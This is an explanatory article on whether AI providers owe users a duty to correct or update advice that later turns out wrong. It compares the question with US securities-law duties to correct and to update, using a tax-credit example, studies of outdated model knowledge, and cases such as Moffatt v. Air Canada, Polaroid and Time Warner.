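# Should AI providers have to update advice that later turns out wrong?

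## How advice from an AI system can turn out wrong later

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask these programs for advice about tax, health, law and travel, and they often act on an answer days or months after reading it. By then the answer may be wrong, either because it contained an error that nobody had noticed or because the law, the facts or the user's situation has changed. The provider is the company that offers the assistant, whether or not it built the underlying model. A provider can sometimes find out that an old answer is wrong before the user does, and it is unsettled whether the provider then has to tell the user.

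Lawyers have debated the same question for ordinary companies, and they distinguish two duties. A duty to correct requires a speaker to fix a statement that was false when made, once the speaker learns it was false. A duty to update requires a speaker to revise a statement that was true when made but that later events have made false or misleading. Much of the difficulty with AI advice is working out which of the two a case resembles, and some cases resemble neither.

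### The tax-credit example

Tax advice is a good example of the difficulty because the rules change often and a wrong answer costs a known amount of money. Using AI for taxes is also common now. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* cites polling by the software company Adobe in which about 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% a year earlier.

Suppose that a government offers a tax credit that pays back part of the fees for a training course, and that households above a certain income cannot claim it. In March a user describes a course and a salary to an assistant and asks whether the credit applies. The answer is yes. In June the user enrols and pays. By then the yes is in doubt, for one of four reasons:

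- (a) The assistant misread the rule in force. The credit never covered courses of that type.
- (b) The rule changed in May. The legislature lowered the income limit, and the user's household is now above it.
- (c) The provider replaced the model in May. The new model, given the same question and the same rule, answers no.
- (d) The user's income changed. A raise in April put the household over the limit.

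The user may lose the same amount in every case, but the cases differ in whether anyone was at fault in March and who could know about the problem by June. Both depend on how an assistant produces its answers.

### Where an answer comes from

An AI assistant is built on a language model, which is trained on a very large body of text. That text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the model by itself has no information about anything later. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a test of how well models can judge their own knowledge, lists the reported cutoffs: September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5, October 2023 for the older GPT-4o and December 2023 for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published none for its V3.2 model. A user who asked GPT-5 the tax question in March 2026 would, if the model had no other source, get an answer based on text at least eighteen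 months old.

A model can give an outdated answer without sounding doubtful. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) used dated entries in the public database Wikidata to sort 3,511 questions by whether the true answer had changed since each model's cutoff. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it found a signal for outdated knowledge that was separate from the models' uncertainty. A check that relies on how sure a model is will miss that signal.

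In early 2026, an expert at West Virginia University asked ChatGPT whether tips were taxable. WVU Today's *WVU expert details important considerations for taxpayers using AI for tax preparation* (2026) quotes the reply that "no federal law currently makes tip income tax-free". Congress had created a deduction for certain tips the year before. The training cutoff explains the mistake, but the answer was already false when given, so it belongs to variant (a) rather than to advice that became wrong later.

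Training text can also be wrong from the day it is published. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) examined errors that the European Union had officially corrected in its own legislation. In one public dataset of legal training text, 1,989 of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could test remained uncorrected. The French text of one directive, for instance, set the minimum period for keeping certain records at one year instead of two. Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors of this kind without giving them any documents. Most answers committed to neither version, but of the 127 that committed to one, 57 gave the faulty version. When Gracia showed the models both versions with dates and labels, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. Without labels, the five models together did little better than chance. The study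 is small, an AI model did almost all the reading and grading, and Gracia could not show that the wrong answers came from the datasets. The results do suggest that the models lacked information about which version applied, since the larger ones used it when they had it.

Many assistants can search the web before answering, and a search in March would probably find the rule in force in March. But that doesn't help a user who saves the answer and acts on it in June without asking again.

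Providers also replace the models behind their assistants, often without changing the product name, so a returning user may be asking a different system. Answers can vary even when the model stays the same. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a test in which three staff members asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same seven questions and got inconsistent answers when they repeated a question.

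A model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) explains that the software resends the conversation with each new message, and that what companies call memory is mostly a store of notes that the software feeds back to the model. A correction a user makes in one conversation therefore often doesn't carry over to later ones. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory draws on past chats, saved notes and connected sources such as email. It does not retain every detail, and temporary chats add nothing to it. The conversation itself is saved separately in the user's history until the user deletes it, so a record of the March answer would be there.

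What an AI system remembers about a user can also go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes a background process that revises the system's notes over time, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. This helps in later conversations but doesn't change answers the system has already given.

### Fault and knowledge in the four variants

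Rosenblum's 1991 law review article about companies that issue securities distinguishes two duties. The duty to correct covers a statement that the company "discovers was misleading when made", and the duty to update covers a statement that "was accurate when made, but later became misleading". In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc* (1995), a shareholder sued an engine maker over its silence about rising warranty costs. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, started from the rule that silence, even about important facts, is not fraud unless the speaker had a duty to speak. It accepted a duty to correct but declined to adopt a duty to update, which remains in dispute.

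Variant (a), in which the answer was already false when given in March, matches the duty to correct. The provider may have been careless, or it may have taken every sensible precaution and still got it wrong. Either way, the duty to correct starts when the provider learns of the mistake, say in April, when a tax lawyer writes in to complain. A provider that was blameless in March can be at fault in May for having kept quiet since April. False answers like this are not rare. The New York Times gave four chatbots eight fictional tax situations, and they missed the correct refund or bill by more than $2,000 on average (*A word to the wise*, The Star, 2026).

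In variant (b), nobody was at fault in March, because the answer was true. The duty to update concerns cases like this. The new fact is public, so the argument for a notice can't rest on secret knowledge. It has to rest on the user having no reason to look again, while the provider may have a record that this person asked. The securities cases fit less closely than it first appears, because the Seventh Circuit described the disputed duty as one about predictions, and "the credit applies to you" reads like a statement of present law. But a person who asks in March about a course that starts in June also hears a forecast that the rule will still stand when the fees are due.

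Neither duty applies to variant (c) until someone settles which reading of the rule is right. If the new model is right, the March answer was false all along, and the case is (a), discovered through the new model. If the old model was right, a correction notice (a message telling a person that a specific earlier answer was wrong or is out of date) would spread an error. The rule may also be ambiguous enough that a careful human adviser could go either way, in which case the flaw in the March answer was its certainty. Because answers vary so much each time a question is asked, a disagreement between versions is weak evidence that the older one was wrong. A provider would see the disagreement only if it put old questions to the new model.

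Read literally, the duty to update covers variant (d), because the answer was true until a later event made it false. But the user already knows about the raise, and the provider can hardly have a duty to report a fact it does not have. If the March answer gave the income limit, nothing in it has become false, and the user has the information needed to notice the problem. If the user mentions the raise to the same assistant in April while asking about something else, the provider's systems may then contain both the old answer and the fact that makes it wrong. It is hard to say whether storing both pieces of information amounts to knowing what follows from them, a question that a human adviser with a single client rarely faces.

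Human tax advisers work under a similar rule. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, revised its tax standards with effect from January 2024. According to *The Tax Adviser*'s *Understanding the updated tax ethical standards*, an accountant who finds an error in a client's filed return must promptly tell the client and recommend a remedy, but one who gave sound advice before the law changed has no obligation to revise it. *Navigating the Revised Statements on Standards for Tax Services* (Christakos and Christakos, 2024) describes an exception: an adviser who helps carry out a plan must disclose developments since its design. Client and adviser can also agree on more, as the AICPA's *FAQs for Statement on Standards for Tax Services No. 7* (2025) noted of the older standard. The comparison with the example is imperfect because the rule on errors concerns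 returns, not advice as such. Still, accountants know their clients by name and charge for their time, and their profession has declined to accept variant (b) as a general duty. That is some reason not to impose it on a provider with hundreds of millions of users. The exception, however, is a reason to impose a duty to update on an assistant that fills in the claim form itself.

### Why the duty would fall on a company

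Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity such as a company, can owe a legal duty. AI systems do not have that status, and some US states have moved to prevent them from ever getting it. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise personhood in artificial intelligence, land, weather and plants, among other things. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status, and criticises these laws as premature and too categorical. It objects to closing the question permanently, but does not suggest that today's assistants could be defendants.

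After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website answered that a traveller could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the tribunal member understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

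California has since barred a related defence. Under the section printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, though other defences remain open. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on January 1, 2026. In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich ruled in May 2026 that the summaries Google's AI places above search results are Google's own statements. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), the court also rejected the argument that advising users to check the results relieves the company of responsibility for them. Providers use contracts to try to place the risk on users instead. For example, *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms, under which customers use the service "SOLELY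 AT YOUR OWN RISK". Such a clause may shift a loss from the company to the user, but not to the model.

The practical reasons are at least as strong as the legal ones. A model that gave advice in March has no record of it and may be out of service by June. The provider has the conversation, the account details and the release dates, and it can message the user. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, bases a moral argument on the developer's control over model updates, memory and monitoring. Users can neither see nor check the developer's decisions about these, so Lange compares the developer to a fiduciary, someone who must act in another's interest as a trustee does. The resulting duties include telling users about material changes to the system as they happen and finding out about harms that the developer could detect. When two companies share control, as when an airline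 runs a chatbot on another firm's model, they share the duties.

Lange's account has limits that matter for the tax example. It covers people who have come to rely on a system through extended use, so it might not cover someone who asked a single question. Its measures are about how companies should organise themselves, not about individual lawsuits. It would have companies disclose changes to the system, but not go back over particular answers.

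### Four steps from error to remedy

A duty of either kind can help the person who asked in March only if the provider learns of the error, finds the people it affects and reaches them, and those people act in time. The following sections examine these four steps using court decisions on when a speaker must correct or update, the records of fields that already warn people afterwards, experiments on corrections, measurements of deployed AI systems, and reports of what companies did after their systems gave wrong answers.

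A provider may learn of an error only by luck. Air Canada learned of its chatbot's mistake because Moffatt emailed a screenshot, and an employee replied that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. If a provider's duty begins only when it knows of an error, it has a reason not to look for errors, which is why Lange treats avoidable ignorance as a breach in itself. A new statute is public, but a misreading like the one in (a) may go unnoticed in thousands of conversations.

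To find the affected people, the provider has to search those conversations for the ones in which the error mattered. In variant (b), it mattered only for users whose household income lies between the new limit and the old one, and some of them never gave a figure. The precision of the search is the share of notices that go to people whose answer was affected, and it will be very low if the provider writes to every user who ever mentioned the credit. The provider may also be unable to reach users who deleted the chat or stopped using the service.

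Losses at each step compound, so a provider can do fairly well at all four steps and still get a poor result. If a provider learned of 70% of its errors, found 70% of the people affected, reached 70% of those, and 70% of the people it reached acted in time, about 24% of the affected users would benefit. These figures are invented, but others would compound in the same way.

Whether a notice arrives in time depends on the decision it affects. In variant (b), the law changes in May and the fees fall due in June, so the provider has a few weeks to complete the first three steps. A notice in July would come too late to save the user the fees, but early enough to keep the user from claiming the credit on a tax return the following spring.

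## The duty to correct statements that were false when made

In variant (a) of the tax example, the March answer was wrong from the start and the provider learns this later. Judges have dealt with such cases since at least 1880, first in disputes between parties to a deal and later in lawsuits over company shares.

### The rule between parties to a deal

The general American rule appears in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute, a private body, published in 1977. Until a business transaction is complete, section 551(2)(c) requires each party to take reasonable care to tell the other about any later discovery that they know makes their earlier statement "untrue or misleading". The rule covers statements that were true when made and statements that the speaker only believed were true, so it includes both the duty to update and the duty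 to correct. A party who breaks the rule is liable as though they had denied the fact they withheld.

Suppose a van seller tells a buyer that the engine is two years old, then finds an invoice showing that it is nine. If the sale has not closed, the seller has to tell the buyer about the invoice. Section 551(2)(c) imposes no duty after the sale closes, and it imposes none on a mechanic who gave the wrong age but has no part in the sale.

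The Oregon Supreme Court applied the exclusion of outsiders in *United States Nat. Bank of Oregon v. Fought* (1981). Miller's International owed a bank more than $1.4 million and agreed to pay all its receipts into an account that the bank controlled. Every two weeks, the bank reviewed a list of cheques and decided which to allow. The company's president then began diverting receipts into a personal account. The company's outside accountants knew this but kept preparing and delivering the lists. The bank lost more than $100,000. The court held that section 551 did not apply because the accountants were not parties to a business transaction with the bank. But it sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether they had misled the bank knowingly or recklessly. That would be ordinary deceit, which requires no transaction between the two sides.

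The Oregon judges also looked into the rule's origins and found little authority for it. The drafters' notes from the 1930s rely on three cases. The main one is *Brownlie v. Campbell* (1880), in which the British judge Lord Blackburn said that someone who discovers that an honest statement was untrue "can no longer honestly keep up that silence". The drafters attributed a different sentence to him, which the Oregon judges could not find in the law report but considered a fair paraphrase. The other two cases contradict each other, and both concern merchants whose statements about their finances had gone out of date. The court wrote that these cases, if they were the only sources, were "a slender reed", but it did not think the principle itself was wrong. One judge added that a Restatement is not a statute, so the section is law in a state only as far as that state's courts accept it.

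Some courts have held people liable for failing to correct a statement that was true when made but later became false. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Wayport, Inc. Litigation* (2013), the investment fund Trellis was negotiating to buy shares from Brett Stewart, the first chief executive of the Wi-Fi company Wayport. In June 2007 a Trellis partner truthfully told Stewart by email that the fund was not aware of any "bluebirds of happiness" at Wayport, meaning unexpected good news. Three weeks later Wayport sold a group of patents to Cisco for $9.5 million. Trellis learned of the sale in July, and in September it bought 100,000 more shares from Stewart at $2.50 each without mentioning it. AT&T bought the whole company the next year for $7.20 a share. The court found that Trellis had committed fraud and awarded Stewart $470,000, subject to adjustment.

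A second fund, New Enterprise Associates, bought shares from Stewart in the same round and did not tell him about the patent sale either. The court ruled in its favour because it had never made a statement that the sale could make untrue. The Trellis email was true when sent, so *Wayport* is strictly a case about updating. But the distinction between the two funds also applies to correction, where the duty falls on those who have made a statement.

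### Rule 10b-5 and silence

Section 551 fits share trading badly. Most investors buy from strangers on an exchange, so the company whose statement misled them is not a party to the deal. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, usually governs these cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued it under a 1934 statute. It bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as omissions of material fact that make a statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding what to do.

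A shareholder who sues under the rule must prove a material misstatement or omission connected with a purchase or sale, reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The shareholder must also prove scienter, a guilty state of mind that covers intent to deceive and, in many courts, recklessness. An honest mistake is therefore not fraud when the company makes it.

Silence is not fraud unless there is a duty to speak, and the Supreme Court held in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) that merely having information the market lacks does not create that duty. *The Status of the Duty to Update* (Brill, 1998) describes how the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, later listed three situations that can create it: insiders are trading in the company's shares, a statute or regulation requires disclosure, or the company's earlier disclosures were "inaccurate, incomplete or misleading". The duty to correct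 comes from the third.

The duty to correct matters mostly between scheduled reports, when a company finds out that something it said earlier was wrong and no other disclosure requirement applies. US public companies report every quarter, and they must also announce certain events, such as the end of a major contract, within four business days. *The Duties to Correct and Update* (Mendelsohn and Brush, 2015) advises companies to check these requirements first.

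### The duty step by step

The Seventh Circuit gave a compact definition in the case about engine warranty costs, and it breaks down into four steps. Brill's example of an earnings announcement illustrates them:

1. The company makes a historical statement, meaning one about past or present facts. It announces that earnings grew by 10% last quarter.
2. It believes the statement. If it knew the figure was false, it has committed ordinary fraud, and nobody needs a separate duty to hold it liable.
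3. It later finds information showing that the statement was wrong on the day it was made. Earnings had in fact grown by 6%.
4. It must then correct the statement within a reasonable time.

A company has no duty to correct a false statement, and so cannot breach that duty, until it learns of the error. A federal court in Missouri made this explicit in *Rose v. Arkansas Valley Environmental & Utility Authority* (1983), one of the first decisions to use the name "duty to correct".

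The duty to correct differs from the duty to update because it applies only if the contrary facts already existed when the company spoke. The Eleventh Circuit drew this line for accountants in *Rudolph v. Arthur Andersen & Co.* (1986). An accountant who learns of ordinary business news after finishing a report need not disclose it, unless the news shows that the report was wrong when issued. In a 1979 release, the SEC limited the duty to correct to cases where the company knows, or has reason to know, that people are still relying on the statement.

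Not everyone accepts the reasoning behind the duty. In a treatise quoted by Mendelsohn and Brush, J. Robert Brown points out that a company breaks no fraud rule when it makes an honest error. Brown argues that, from then on, a statement that was always false is no different in practice from one that later events made false, so the reason for requiring companies to correct only the first "remains obscure". Gregory Porter went further in 2000 and called the duties to correct and to update "mythical", since the general rules would require the same disclosure anyway. Brill, by contrast, thinks the wording of Rule 10b-5 expressly requires the duty to correct.

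Brown is right that an investor loses as much whether a statement was false when made or became false later. The better defence of the distinction is that updating places a heavier burden on the speaker. A company that corrects has to act on errors in its own past statements, while one that updates, as Brill notes, has to monitor many more statements in case later events make them wrong.

### The Dalkon Shield case

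The drug company A. H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive device, in 1970. In that year's annual report, the company said the Shield caused less cramping and bleeding than other intrauterine devices and gave "greater protection against pregnancy". It called the Shield one of its most successful products in the 1971 report and praised it again in a prospectus of March 1972.

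The Second Circuit's *Ross v. A. H. Robins Co., Inc* (1979) describes what two shareholders, Kalman and Anita Ross, alleged happened next. An unpublished study of April 1972 found that women using the device became pregnant significantly more often than the 1970 report had indicated. They also had it removed more often because of pain, bleeding or infection. There was an "alarming increase" in infected miscarriages and in deaths in 1972 and 1973, but the company did not correct its earlier statements. The Rosses bought 100 shares in July 1973. News of the medical problems began to come out in May 1974, more than 500 injury lawsuits followed, and the shares fell from about $19 to $13.

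Later courts quote the trial court's ruling in *Ross v. AH Robins Co., Inc* (Southern District of New York, 1979) on the duty to correct. Judge Pierce wrote that a company must "correct or revise" an earlier statement for as long as it remains "alive", the courts' term for a statement that reasonable people still rely on. Robins argued that its 1970 and 1971 reports were no longer alive once it published the 1972 report. Pierce agreed that time can end the duty, and that general financial information in a two-year-old report may be stale. But no fixed period applies, and investors might reasonably rely on claims about a product's safety until the company publicly corrects them.

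Neither court decided whether Robins had broken the duty. Pierce dismissed the lawsuit because he held that a different section of the 1934 statute provided the only remedy for false statements in papers filed with the SEC, and that the Rosses had not described the alleged fraud in enough detail. The Second Circuit rejected the first reason and accepted the second, but gave the Rosses one last chance to rewrite their complaint.

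Lawyers have disagreed ever since about which duty *Ross* concerns. Pierce described statements that were "accurate when made", which is the language of updating. Brill argues that Pierce applied the rule for updating to facts that call for correction, because the 1970 claims were inaccurate from the beginning. The complaint supports both readings. If the 1972 study was right about pregnancy rates, the 1970 figures were probably false when Robins printed them, but the rise in deaths during 1972 and 1973 came later. A company that receives bad news about something it has said may not know at first whether the statement was false when made or has become false since.

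### What a company does not have to correct

Courts have limited the duty in several ways, and Mendelsohn and Brush collect the leading cases. For example, a company need not correct a vague statement. In *Grossman v. Novell, Inc.* (1997), the software company Novell had said that a merger would not "dilute future earnings". Earnings fell after the merger, and a shareholder sued. The Tenth Circuit held that the statement was "too vague and indefinite" to create a duty. It also relied on the shareholder's failure to allege facts showing that the statement was false given what Novell knew at the time, and on Novell's warning that its earnings fluctuated.

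In 2013, a New York court let investors in Facebook's stock market debut go ahead with a claim against the NASDAQ exchange. They alleged that NASDAQ had praised the speed and reliability of its trading platform, and that its own tests had then revealed weaknesses that it did not disclose. The judge found that what NASDAQ had said about the platform were statements of existing fact that anyone could check. Specific statements are more likely to create a duty to correct, which gives speakers some incentive to be vague.

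A company also does not have to correct a statement because of unreliable contrary information. In *In re HealthCare Compare Corp. Securities Litigation* (1996), the company had publicly agreed with analysts' estimates of its revenue and earnings. An internal memorandum then cast considerable doubt on the estimates. Within two months of its statements, the company announced that its results would be much lower, and its shares lost more than 30% in a day. The shareholders argued that the company should have corrected its statements as soon as it had the memorandum, because the facts behind the memorandum predated those statements. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, saying that a company may keep internal estimates to itself unless they are so certain that they show the published figures to be materially misleading. A New York court applied similar reasoning to auditors in 2013, holding that market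 rumours and accusations from a competitor's finance chief did not oblige them to correct an audit opinion.

This limit prevents companies from alarming people over every internal doubt, though it also favours a company that leaves its doubts uninvestigated.

Forecasts are mostly exempt as well, because a forecast that turns out wrong was not necessarily false when the company made it. The Third Circuit recognised an exception in *Burlington Coat Factory* (1997) for a company that discovers it "misread a vital piece of data" behind the forecast. A company that publishes a forecast implies that the data behind it are accurate, and the duty to correct covers that implied claim because it is a historical statement.

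### How fast, and by what channel

No court has set a number of days for making a correction. In *In re Yahoo! Inc. Securities Litigation* (2012), Yahoo, an investor in the Chinese company Alibaba, had said that Alibaba's strategy for its payment service, Alipay, was "fantastic" and that Alipay was "creating a lot of value". Yahoo then learned that, before it made those remarks, a major investor in Alibaba had ended Yahoo's and Alibaba's control rights over Alipay. The California court held that this gave rise to a duty to correct, but it rejected the claim because Yahoo had made the correction within a reasonable time. "Fantastic" hardly seems more definite than Novell's assurance about earnings, but the different treatment may partly reflect that Yahoo was describing the present while Novell was making a prediction.

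A company may take time to investigate. In *Higginbotham v. Baxter International* (2007), shareholders complained that the medical products company Baxter disclosed bad news on July 22, 2004, when it could have done so in June or early July. The Seventh Circuit replied that "taking the time necessary to get things right is both proper and lawful." It also found no rule requiring a company to update its quarterly reports more often than quarterly. The decision gives companies considerable leeway, but the wait in *Higginbotham* lasted weeks, while the Rosses alleged a delay of about two years.

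The main guidance on how to deliver a correction is a footnote in *United States v. Schiff* (2010), where the Third Circuit suggested that a company should make it "in a timely fashion and preferably by using the same medium" as the original statement. A company would normally correct a mistake in a press release with another press release. The *Wayport* case shows why the medium matters. Stewart learned of the patent sale from three sentences in the notes to the company's accounts, which reached him a month after he had sold his last shares.

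### Widely accepted, rarely breached

Courts accept the duty to correct more readily than the duty to update. The First Circuit began its description of the duty to correct in *Backman v. Polaroid Corp.* (1990) with the word "obviously", and Brill found no court that questioned the duty's existence. Even the Seventh Circuit, which refused to adopt a duty to update in the engine case, let the shareholder continue with a claim that the company had failed to correct a statement.

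Mendelsohn and Brush conclude that courts have usually hesitated to hold companies liable for breaking either duty. The shareholders lost on this point in *Novell*, *HealthCare Compare*, *Burlington Coat Factory* and *Yahoo*, and the NASDAQ ruling and the engine case only allowed claims to continue. Part of the reason is that these are fraud claims, so a shareholder has to describe the fraud in detail at the outset, which the Rosses failed to do, and then prove a guilty state of mind.

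The duty may influence companies even though few lawsuits succeed. Mendelsohn and Brush report that many companies, unsure what the law requires, disclose important events promptly. They advise companies to revise a specific statement as soon as they find it was materially false. A company that does so gives shareholders little to sue over, so court records are poor evidence of how often companies correct their mistakes.

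## The disputed duty to update statements that were true when made

In variant (b) of the tax example, the March answer was true until a new law made it false in May. Companies that issue securities face the same problem when later events make an accurate statement false. No federal securities statute or rule imposes a specific duty to update, according to *Duty to Update Previously Disclosed Information*, a guide for companies from the law firm Venable. Any such duty has to come from judges' interpretation of Rule 10b-5, which bans omissions that make a statement misleading. Federal appeals courts set the law for their own regions, and they disagree. Those covering New York, Pennsylvania and Florida have accepted some version of the duty, while the one covering Illinois has rejected it. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

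### The Polaroid case

One of the early descriptions of the duty comes from a case that investors eventually lost. In the spring of 1978 Polaroid launched Polavision, an instant movie camera, and projected sales of 200,000 units that year. By December it expected to sell fewer than half as many. In its November report to shareholders, Polaroid highlighted record sales and earnings and mentioned three times that Polavision was causing substantial expenses. That month it also told its Austrian supplier to halt production and keep the cutback secret. Polaroid announced more of the bad news in February 1979, and its shares fell by about 20%. A jury found for investors who had bought shares in the six weeks before the announcement and put their loss at $9.75 a share.

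The full First Circuit reversed the verdict in *Backman v. Polaroid Corporation* (1990). Judge Aldrich accepted that, in special circumstances, a correct statement may have a "forward intent and connotation" that investors can reasonably rely on. If that meaning is clear and the facts change, the company may have to say more. But he found no such meaning in the November report. Polaroid had told shareholders that Polavision was reducing its earnings, which was true in November and still true in February. The investors wanted the company to add facts about sales and production that it had never discussed, and Aldrich did not regard adding them as updating.

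He also worried about where a broader duty would stop, asking how long Polaroid would have had to report changes if it had announced profits from Polavision. The investors answered that a jury could decide, which he called "scarcely reassuring". Judge Bownes agreed that companies need not update accurate statements about the past. He dissented because he thought a jury could have found the November report misleading on the day it came out, since Polaroid had buried a few words about expenses in a glowing account of its year.

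Courts on both sides of the dispute agree that later events cannot make a true statement about a particular day false. If a company accurately reports having 500 employees on January 1, layoffs in March do not make that report false. The courts disagree about plans, forecasts and promises.

### Time Warner's two plans

When Time bought Warner Communications in 1989, the combined company took on more than $10 billion of debt. It campaigned publicly for international "strategic partners" who would invest billions, but it formed only two partnerships, both much smaller than it had hoped. In June 1991 it proposed to raise the money by selling new shares to its existing shareholders instead. Its share price fell from $117 to $94 in a week. Investors who had bought shares in the previous six months sued, saying the company should have told them that the partnership talks were going badly and that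 it was considering the share sale.

In the Second Circuit's *In re Time Warner Inc. Securities Litigation* (1993), Judge Newman agreed that a duty to update opinions and projections may arise when later events make them misleading. But he rejected the claim about the talks because the executives had only expressed hope. None of them had predicted a deal by a certain date or even called one likely, so their statements lacked "definite positive projections" that the failing talks could contradict.

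Newman let the claim about the share sale continue. Time Warner had announced that it planned to reduce its debt by finding partners, and a reasonable investor might have concluded that the company expected partners to solve the whole problem. Partners would probably have raised the share price, while a sale of new shares would probably lower it. Newman held that a company in this position may have to disclose another approach once it is under "active and serious consideration". The trial judge had thought disclosure necessary only when the company could not carry out both plans. Newman found that too narrow, since a secret plan can change the meaning of a public one even if both are possible.

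The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to proceed. Judge Winter dissented because he found the company's alleged motive implausible, but he agreed that Time Warner should have disclosed the particular share sale it was considering.

The Second Circuit has since mostly stressed the duty's limits. In a 1998 decision about IBM, it held that companies need not update "vague statements of optimism or expressions of opinion". Simpson Thacher's *Southern District of New York Fiscal Strategy Related Statements Are Not Misleading* (2016) describes a trial court applying that decision and *Time Warner* to China Gerui. The court held that a company may describe one financial strategy while considering another, provided it has not emphasised the first. Time Warner, by contrast, had heavily promoted its preferred plan.

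### The Seventh Circuit's refusal

In the 1995 engine warranty case, the Seventh Circuit declined to adopt a duty to update, mainly because of the text of Rule 10b-5. The rule bans omissions that make a statement misleading "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made", which Judge Kanne read as ruling out liability for circumstances that arise afterwards. He added that securities law assesses a statement from the speaker's position at the time, so a true statement does not become fraudulent because things later go wrong.

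Kanne then asked what factual claims a prediction contains. Following an earlier decision from Washington, the Seventh Circuit recognised only two: that the speaker makes the prediction in good faith, and that the speaker has a reasonable basis for it. Both concern the day the prediction is made. If a company honestly and reasonably forecasts in January that it will earn $1 a share, a strike in March cannot change what it believed or what evidence it had then.

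Newman's reasoning in *Time Warner* suggests a reply. He agreed that the company's statements about partners were not fraudulent when executives made them, but he thought the wrong came later, when the company began to consider the share sale and kept quiet about it. The textual dispute therefore depends on when the alleged fraud occurred. If it occurred when the statement was made, Kanne is right that later events are irrelevant. If the fraud consists of staying silent while investors rely on a statement that has become misleading, later events are part of it. Kanne's reading fits the words of the rule more easily, since "were made" points to the past, but Newman's fits better with the purpose of preventing investors from trading on false beliefs that the company created and could easily correct.

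The Seventh Circuit later added an argument about the design of the whole system, in a case against Abbott Laboratories. For years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found faults in quality control at one of Abbott's divisions. On March 17, 1999, it sent another letter threatening severe consequences. Abbott disclosed the FDA's position in September, and in November it agreed to pay a $100 million fine and withdraw 125 products until it improved its quality control. Shareholders who had bought since March argued that Abbott should have corrected its annual report once the letter arrived.

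Abbott had filed that report on March 9, and Judge Easterbrook wrote in the Seventh Circuit's *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001) that the company could not have described a letter that did not yet exist. He used two examples to distinguish correcting from updating. If the report had put Abbott's 1998 income at $500 million when the company had earned $400 million, Abbott would have had to fix the error. If the report had forecast $125 million for the next quarter and the company then earned $100 million, Abbott would have had nothing to correct.

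Easterbrook thought that judges had to keep this distinction clear because US law relies on periodic disclosure. Companies file annual and quarterly reports, which he called "snapshots" of their condition around the filing date. Between reports, they may withhold good or bad news unless a specific rule requires disclosure. Under continuous disclosure, a company would have to publish important news as it happened. The American Law Institute proposed moving toward such a system in 1978, as did an SEC advisory committee in 1996, but neither proposal became law. Easterbrook concluded that judges had no authority to introduce continuous disclosure through a rule against fraud.

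This objection is powerful against a duty to publish all important news, but weaker against a duty to revise a specific statement on which people still rely. Abbott's shareholders could not point to such a statement. The annual report mentioned government regulation in general terms, and the chief executive's remarks about growth were either true or too vague to matter. Judges who accept the duty to update would probably also have ruled for Abbott, because Newman too denied that companies must disclose every fact investors would like to know.

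Whether companies have a duty to update matters more when their scheduled reports are further apart. In 2026 the SEC proposed replacing quarterly reporting with semiannual reporting, which could let an outdated statement stand for about twice as long before the next scheduled report.

### When a forecast is "alive"

The most careful account of which statements need updating lies between these positions and comes from a lawsuit against Burlington Coat Factory, a clothing retailer. On November 1, 1993, the company's chief accounting officer told analysts that he was "comfortable" with their estimates of $1.20 to $1.30 in earnings per share for the year. By the following September, analysts were predicting $1.37. The company then announced actual earnings of $1.12, and its shares fell from $23.25 to $15.75 in a day. Shareholders argued that the company should have told them as soon as it had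 information that would materially change the forecast.

The Third Circuit rejected the claim in *In re Burlington Coat Factory Securities Litigation* (1997), in an opinion by Judge Alito. He treated the officer's remark as equivalent to the company's own forecast. He reasoned that a forecast creates a duty to update only if it contains an implied factual claim that remains "alive" in investors' minds "as a continuing representation". Whether it does depends on what a reasonable investor who knows how the disclosure system works would expect.

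Alito picked out three features of that system. Companies have no general duty to publish all material information outside their periodic reports. A company that accurately reports past success is not promising that the success will continue. And the law encourages companies to publish forecasts by protecting them when a reasonable forecast turns out wrong. An investor who knows all this would take an ordinary earnings forecast to mean only that the company made it reasonably and in good faith, not that it "will continue to hold good even as circumstances change".

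He also predicted that a duty to update would backfire. If every specific forecast required a company to publish all later information that affected the forecast, companies would replace specific forecasts with vague expressions of hope, which the duty would not cover and which are of little use to investors.

The argument about expectations is partly circular. The law does not require updates, so investors do not expect them, and the court then relies on that expectation to decide what the law requires. Alito's prediction that companies would make fewer forecasts is plausible, but he gave no evidence of how many fewer. His strongest point may be that an earnings forecast by its nature implies that circumstances are likely to change. Not every statement about the future implies this, and a test based on what listeners expect could give different results for speakers outside the stock market.
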